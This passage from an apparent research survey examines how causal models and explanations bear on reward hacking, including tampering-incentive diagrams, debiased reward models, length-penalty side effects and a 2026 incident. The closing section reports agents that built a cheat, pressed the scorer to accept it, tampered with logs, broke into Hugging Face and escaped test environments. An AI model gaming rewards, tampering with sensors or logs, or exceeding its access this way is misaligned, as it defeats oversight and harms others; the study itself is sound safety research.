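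The proof depends on the paper's definition of reward, which assigns each reward to an action in a state. The robot can't act after it reaches an end state, so the designer can only reward it for pressing a switch. If the designer could reward it for reaching the safe state, a robot that knows what each switch does would press the right one, and the designer's confusion would do no harm.

False beliefs are thus most dangerous when designers reward a means instead of the outcome they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people often build their own solution into the reward function. The checkpoint reward was a mistake of this kind. Designers may also leave out a penalty for something they wrongly think is impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

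Mechergui and Sreedharan's own remedy is to ask the designer questions. Their program works out which states every optimal policy would visit if the designer's beliefs were true, and which states none would visit. The first group includes all the designer's goals, and the second includes everything the designer wants to avoid. The program then looks for a policy that visits the first group and avoids the second in the real environment. If no such policy exists, it asks about the states that prevent one, for example whether it needs to avoid a certain square.

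The team tested this on five kinds of grid world, the largest with 12 × 12 squares. The program needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid. A simplified version of an earlier method, which infers the intended reward without asking anything, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The program received stored correct answers instead of answers from a user. It also had an exact description of the designer's false beliefs, which would be hard to get from a real person.

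A causal explanation could correct the belief itself. If the designer learned that the left switch leads to the unsafe state, they could rewrite the reward without answering any further questions. The designer is wrong about what the actions do, so the usual objection to environment models, that they describe what actions do and not why the policy chose them, doesn't apply here. Causal explanations may help designers most in cases like this, but Mechergui and Sreedharan tested questions, not explanations. To test this directly, researchers could mislead designers about the switches, show half of them a causal explanation and compare the reward functions the two groups write.

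In such a test, it would matter how the causal graph was made. In Madumal and colleagues' method, a person draws the arrows, and a designer who has confused the switches would draw them the wrong way round. The fitted equations might show that an arrow has no effect, but the short sentences that users read leave out the numbers. A graph learned from data, as in Yu and colleagues' method, would be more likely to conflict with the designer's mistaken belief, if the agent had pressed both switches often enough during training.

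## Theory and training results on reward hacking

A designer with a correct causal graph can also use it before training to work out which variables an agent would benefit from controlling. Some researchers have proved general results about such graphs, and others have used causal methods to train reward functions that are harder to exploit. Both lines of work help show when a causal explanation could reveal reward hacking and when it would miss it.

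### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decision, its reward and everything in between. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws decisions as squares, rewards as diamonds and all other variables as circles. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and every other arrow shows a causal influence. The diagram leaves out the rule for making the decision because it is used to work out what an agent would do under the best possible rule.

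In one example, a program recommends posts to a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the program to change the user's opinions to get more clicks.

To define when an agent has a reason to control a variable X, the paper compares two expected rewards:

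E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the total reward and o is what the agent observes. On the right, everything follows from the agent's actual decision. On the left, X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. If the two sides differ under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In an invented example, a user clicks on 10 per cent of cookery posts, but on 15 per cent after reading inflammatory political posts. Changing the user's opinions then affects the reward even if the cookery posts stay the same.

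Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path of this form:

decision → … → X → … → reward

An agent has an incentive to influence X only if it can affect X and X can affect its reward. The user's opinions meet both conditions. The paper suggests rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences instead. The user's actual opinions then no longer affect the reward, which removes the incentive to change them. The program might still change them as a side effect, which the criterion does not cover.

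If there is a path, some sets of equations that fit the diagram would create the incentive and others would not, but without a path none can. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is, and its conclusions depend on whether its arrows are correct.

### A reward that depends on a sensor

The path criterion is especially useful when a reward depends on a measurement. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Two paths lead to the reward:

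- action → real position → GPS reading → reward
- action → state of the receiver → GPS reading → reward

The designer intended only the first. But the receiver's state is also on a directed path from the action to the reward, so the car may have an incentive to tamper with the receiver.

Suppose the designer also rewards the real outcome, which they can check on a test track. In this invented version, the agent gets 10 for a GPS reading of "arrived" and a further w for actually arriving. It loses 4 for driving there and 1 for triggering the bug.

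| Plan | GPS reading | Real arrival | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the destination | 10 | w | −4 | 6 + w |
| Trigger the bug | 10 | 0 | −1 | 9 |

The car earns more reward by driving than by triggering the bug only if w is greater than 3. With w = 1 it would trigger the bug, and with w = 5 it would drive, but the diagram is the same in both cases. The designer can see from the diagram that the receiver needs checking, then use the numbers to work out whether tampering would earn more reward than driving. Rewarding only the real arrival would remove the incentive to tamper, but away from the test track the designer needs some sensor to know where the car is.

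Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss a way to make a reward less dependent on the agent's latest observation. In their example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, and the reward counts the diamonds it currently sees there. The agent can stick fake pictures of diamonds on its camera, and it earns the most when they cover its whole view. The remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that has to predict what it will see once the fakes come off has reason to keep track of the real diamonds. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly, since the agent could exploit any misinterpretation.

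The criterion is less helpful for a fault like the checkpoint robot's, because the designer deliberately included both paths in the robot's diagram, one through the checkpoint entries and one through the goal.

People who give feedback can be a weak point in the same way as the GPS receiver. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, point out that a person must observe an agent's behaviour before rating it, so the behaviour can influence the person and, through the rating, the reward. They apply the same reasoning to interpretability, in which people examine a network's internal workings before rating the agent. Training shapes those workings, which affect the interpretation and, through it, the reward, so the agent has an incentive to make the interpretation misleading.

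A causal explanation would create the same incentive if it helped determine the reward during training. The risk is smaller if a designer reads the explanation only after training and then corrects the reward function, because the explanation did not affect the reward the agent was trained on. The risk could return if the designer kept retraining the agent until the explanation looked harmless.

### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

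For language models, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard training loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer people preferred, y_l the one they rejected and r the score. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If people mostly chose longer answers, a model can reduce this loss by giving longer answers higher scores, whether or not length was the reason for the choice. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links this kind of failure to causal confusion, and notes that combining several reward models helps but does not eliminate reward hacking.

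Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a reward model whose score would stay the same if only an irrelevant feature of the answer changed. They can't observe the same answer at a different length, so they enforce a weaker condition, which is that scores should be statistically independent of length. They sort answers into groups by length and add a penalty:

λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

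P_m is the distribution of scores in group m. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This can overcorrect if length and quality are in fact correlated, because the better group should then score higher on average. A second, "conditional" version therefore applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

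To test the method on flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80 per cent of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. They trained language models with different reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67 per cent of prompts. That share was 62.64 per cent with the unconditional penalty and 19.78 per cent with the conditional one.

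The improvement may be much smaller than it looks, because a single answer without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a drop in that chance from 99.8 to 96.8 per cent would produce nearly all of the difference. The test also counts uses of a phrase rather than agreement with false claims, and in the published template the user suggests the correct answer.

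The results on other features are mixed. In tests on film reviews, the language model had to classify each review as positive or negative without relying on whether it mentioned a topic such as music. The conditional version reduced this bias for all three topics tested, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from about 74 per cent to 58 per cent. The unconditional version reduced the bias less but raised accuracy to 88 per cent. For length, Wang and colleagues report that both versions had higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

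Their method requires someone to name the irrelevant feature in advance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this by naming the relevant features instead. Their method, Crome, asks a language model which qualities matter for a good answer, such as accuracy. It then creates two kinds of training pair:

- an answer and a rewritten version that is better or worse in one of those qualities, so that the reward model learns to notice the difference;
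- two answers attached to an unrelated question and labelled as a tie, so that it learns to ignore differences that don't matter.

They tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The baselines were an ordinary reward model and RRM, an earlier method that also trains on answers written for other prompts. These are the results for one version, built on the language model Gemma-2-9B:

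| RewardBench category | Ordinary (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90 | 97.12 | 97.54 |
| Difficult chat | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| Average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |

Most of the gain is in safety and reasoning. With the standard loss above and the same language model, Crome still had the best average, but it scored 65.83 per cent on difficult chat, below RRM's 69.15.

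*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) measures how well an answer matches the intent of its prompt by trying to predict the prompt from the answer. Using this measure as an extra training signal raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6 per cent over an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the reward model's representation of an answer into two parts. Only the "causal" part may determine the score. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes the information that makes those predictions possible. Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better language models on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and flattery. But the training objective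 alone doesn't separate causes from correlations. If people tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices and could end up in the "causal" part.

None of these results shows that causal explanations help people, because no participant received one. A causal diagram may have helped the researchers think of their methods, but testing that would require comparing these researchers with others who worked without a diagram.

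### When correcting one feature makes another worse

Even as evidence about reward hacking, a higher benchmark score is weaker than it appears. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that a language model may respond to the correction of one feature by exploiting another. They trained a small language model with a standard reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. As they increased the penalty, answers became shorter, but other things changed too:

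| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so someone who checked only that and length would have thought the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues note that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more confident. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

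They also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem or lowers quality, even if the evaluator knows the real quality of every test answer. The trained model writes new answers, and these depend partly on the model it started from. Their proof constructs four starting models for which all test scores are identical but training ends differently.

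RewardBench is a test of this kind, so Crome's gains there can't show whether it reduces reward hacking. Srivastava and colleagues provide better evidence by using reward models to choose the best of several newly generated answers. When the reward models chose from 32 answers, another language model rated Crome's choice higher 44.79 per cent of the time and the ordinary reward model's 21.88 per cent, with ties in the rest. But choosing among answers puts less optimisation pressure on a reward model than training against it does. The higher win rate also doesn't show whether the chosen answers became overconfident.

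Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. This would require measuring quality and several irrelevant features in the trained model's own answers, and even then the result would cover only the features measured. Twelve of the works showed that quality improved in those answers, but they did not report enough about other features.

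### The missing-variable argument

This limitation also applies to causal explanations. Designers often leave a loophole in a reward function because they overlooked something. If the same designers choose the variables for the causal graph, they may well overlook it again, and the explanation can't include a variable that isn't in the graph.

A designer who never considered that a GPS receiver could malfunction might draw a graph whose only path runs from the car's action to its position and then to the reward. Applying the path criterion to this graph would reveal no incentive to tamper with the receiver. The theorem would still be correct, but the designer would have applied it to the wrong graph. The result could even do harm by reassuring the designer, especially as people can be overconfident when they interpret explanations.

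The argument doesn't apply to every loophole. The checkpoint robot exploited a term its designer had written into the reward function, so a graph that included the reward terms would contain that term. The designer knew about the variable but had overlooked one of its consequences, which a causal chain could reveal.

A designer can also detect that a variable is missing from the graph. If the graph includes the car's real position and predicts a reward only at the destination, a reward for a car parked elsewhere shows that something is missing, although not what. This check requires measuring the position separately from the GPS. If the designer uses the GPS reading as the position, the predicted and actual rewards will match even when the car hasn't moved.

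The argument is strongest when the damage appears in something that neither the reward function nor the graph includes. The length-penalty experiment comes closest to testing this. A graph of length, penalty and reward would have described the intended improvement correctly but omitted the overconfidence. None of the 30 works in the survey had measured confidence in the trained model's answers. This is good evidence that researchers can overlook the same feature both when they design a correction and when they evaluate it. It doesn't show how often people would leave such a feature out of a causal graph, because nobody in the experiment drew one.

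Programs can learn the graph from data, which helps when the designer has the right variables but the wrong arrows between them, as when someone confuses two switches. Learning the graph doesn't help if nobody listed the relevant variable, and in CausalXRL experts still choose the variables. Crome partly avoids this problem because nobody has to list the irrelevant features. But a language model lists the relevant ones, and if it left out honesty about uncertainty, for example, the rewritten answers would not teach the reward model to value it.

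Yang and colleagues' method goes further and requires no named features. They acknowledge that it is hard to anticipate every way a language model might exploit a reward. But the learned parts are unlabeled lists of numbers, so a designer can't read them as an explanation. Someone would first have to work out what they represent, and could overlook the loophole while doing so.

A more practical reply is to have someone other than the reward function's designer choose the variables. A sensor engineer would probably think of a faulty receiver even if the designer did not. Drawing the graph might also help the designer, since adding an arrow into "GPS reading" could prompt them to ask what else affects it. Researchers could test both ideas by giving designers a task with a known loophole and asking them to write a reward function and then a list of variables. They could compare these lists with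 lists from people who had not seen the reward function. If the designers who missed the loophole also left out its variable more often than the other group did, that would directly support the argument.

### How investigators detected reward hacking in 2026

In the best-documented case of 2026, investigators learned about reward hacking by examining what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and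 also tried to tamper with logs. The score played the same role for these agents as the GPS reading does for the car.

According to METR's account, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The LessWrong version quotes the written reasoning of one agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's uploads malicious.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal benchmark solutions, and Anthropic reported similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates such incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it did to avoid detection.

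METR now wants investigators to find out what "motives" led to the misbehaviour and how training produced them, questions that a causal explanation is supposed to answer. None of these published accounts mentions an explanation derived from an explicit causal model. That is only weak evidence that nobody used one, because the accounts are brief and were not gathered through a dedicated search for such explanations.
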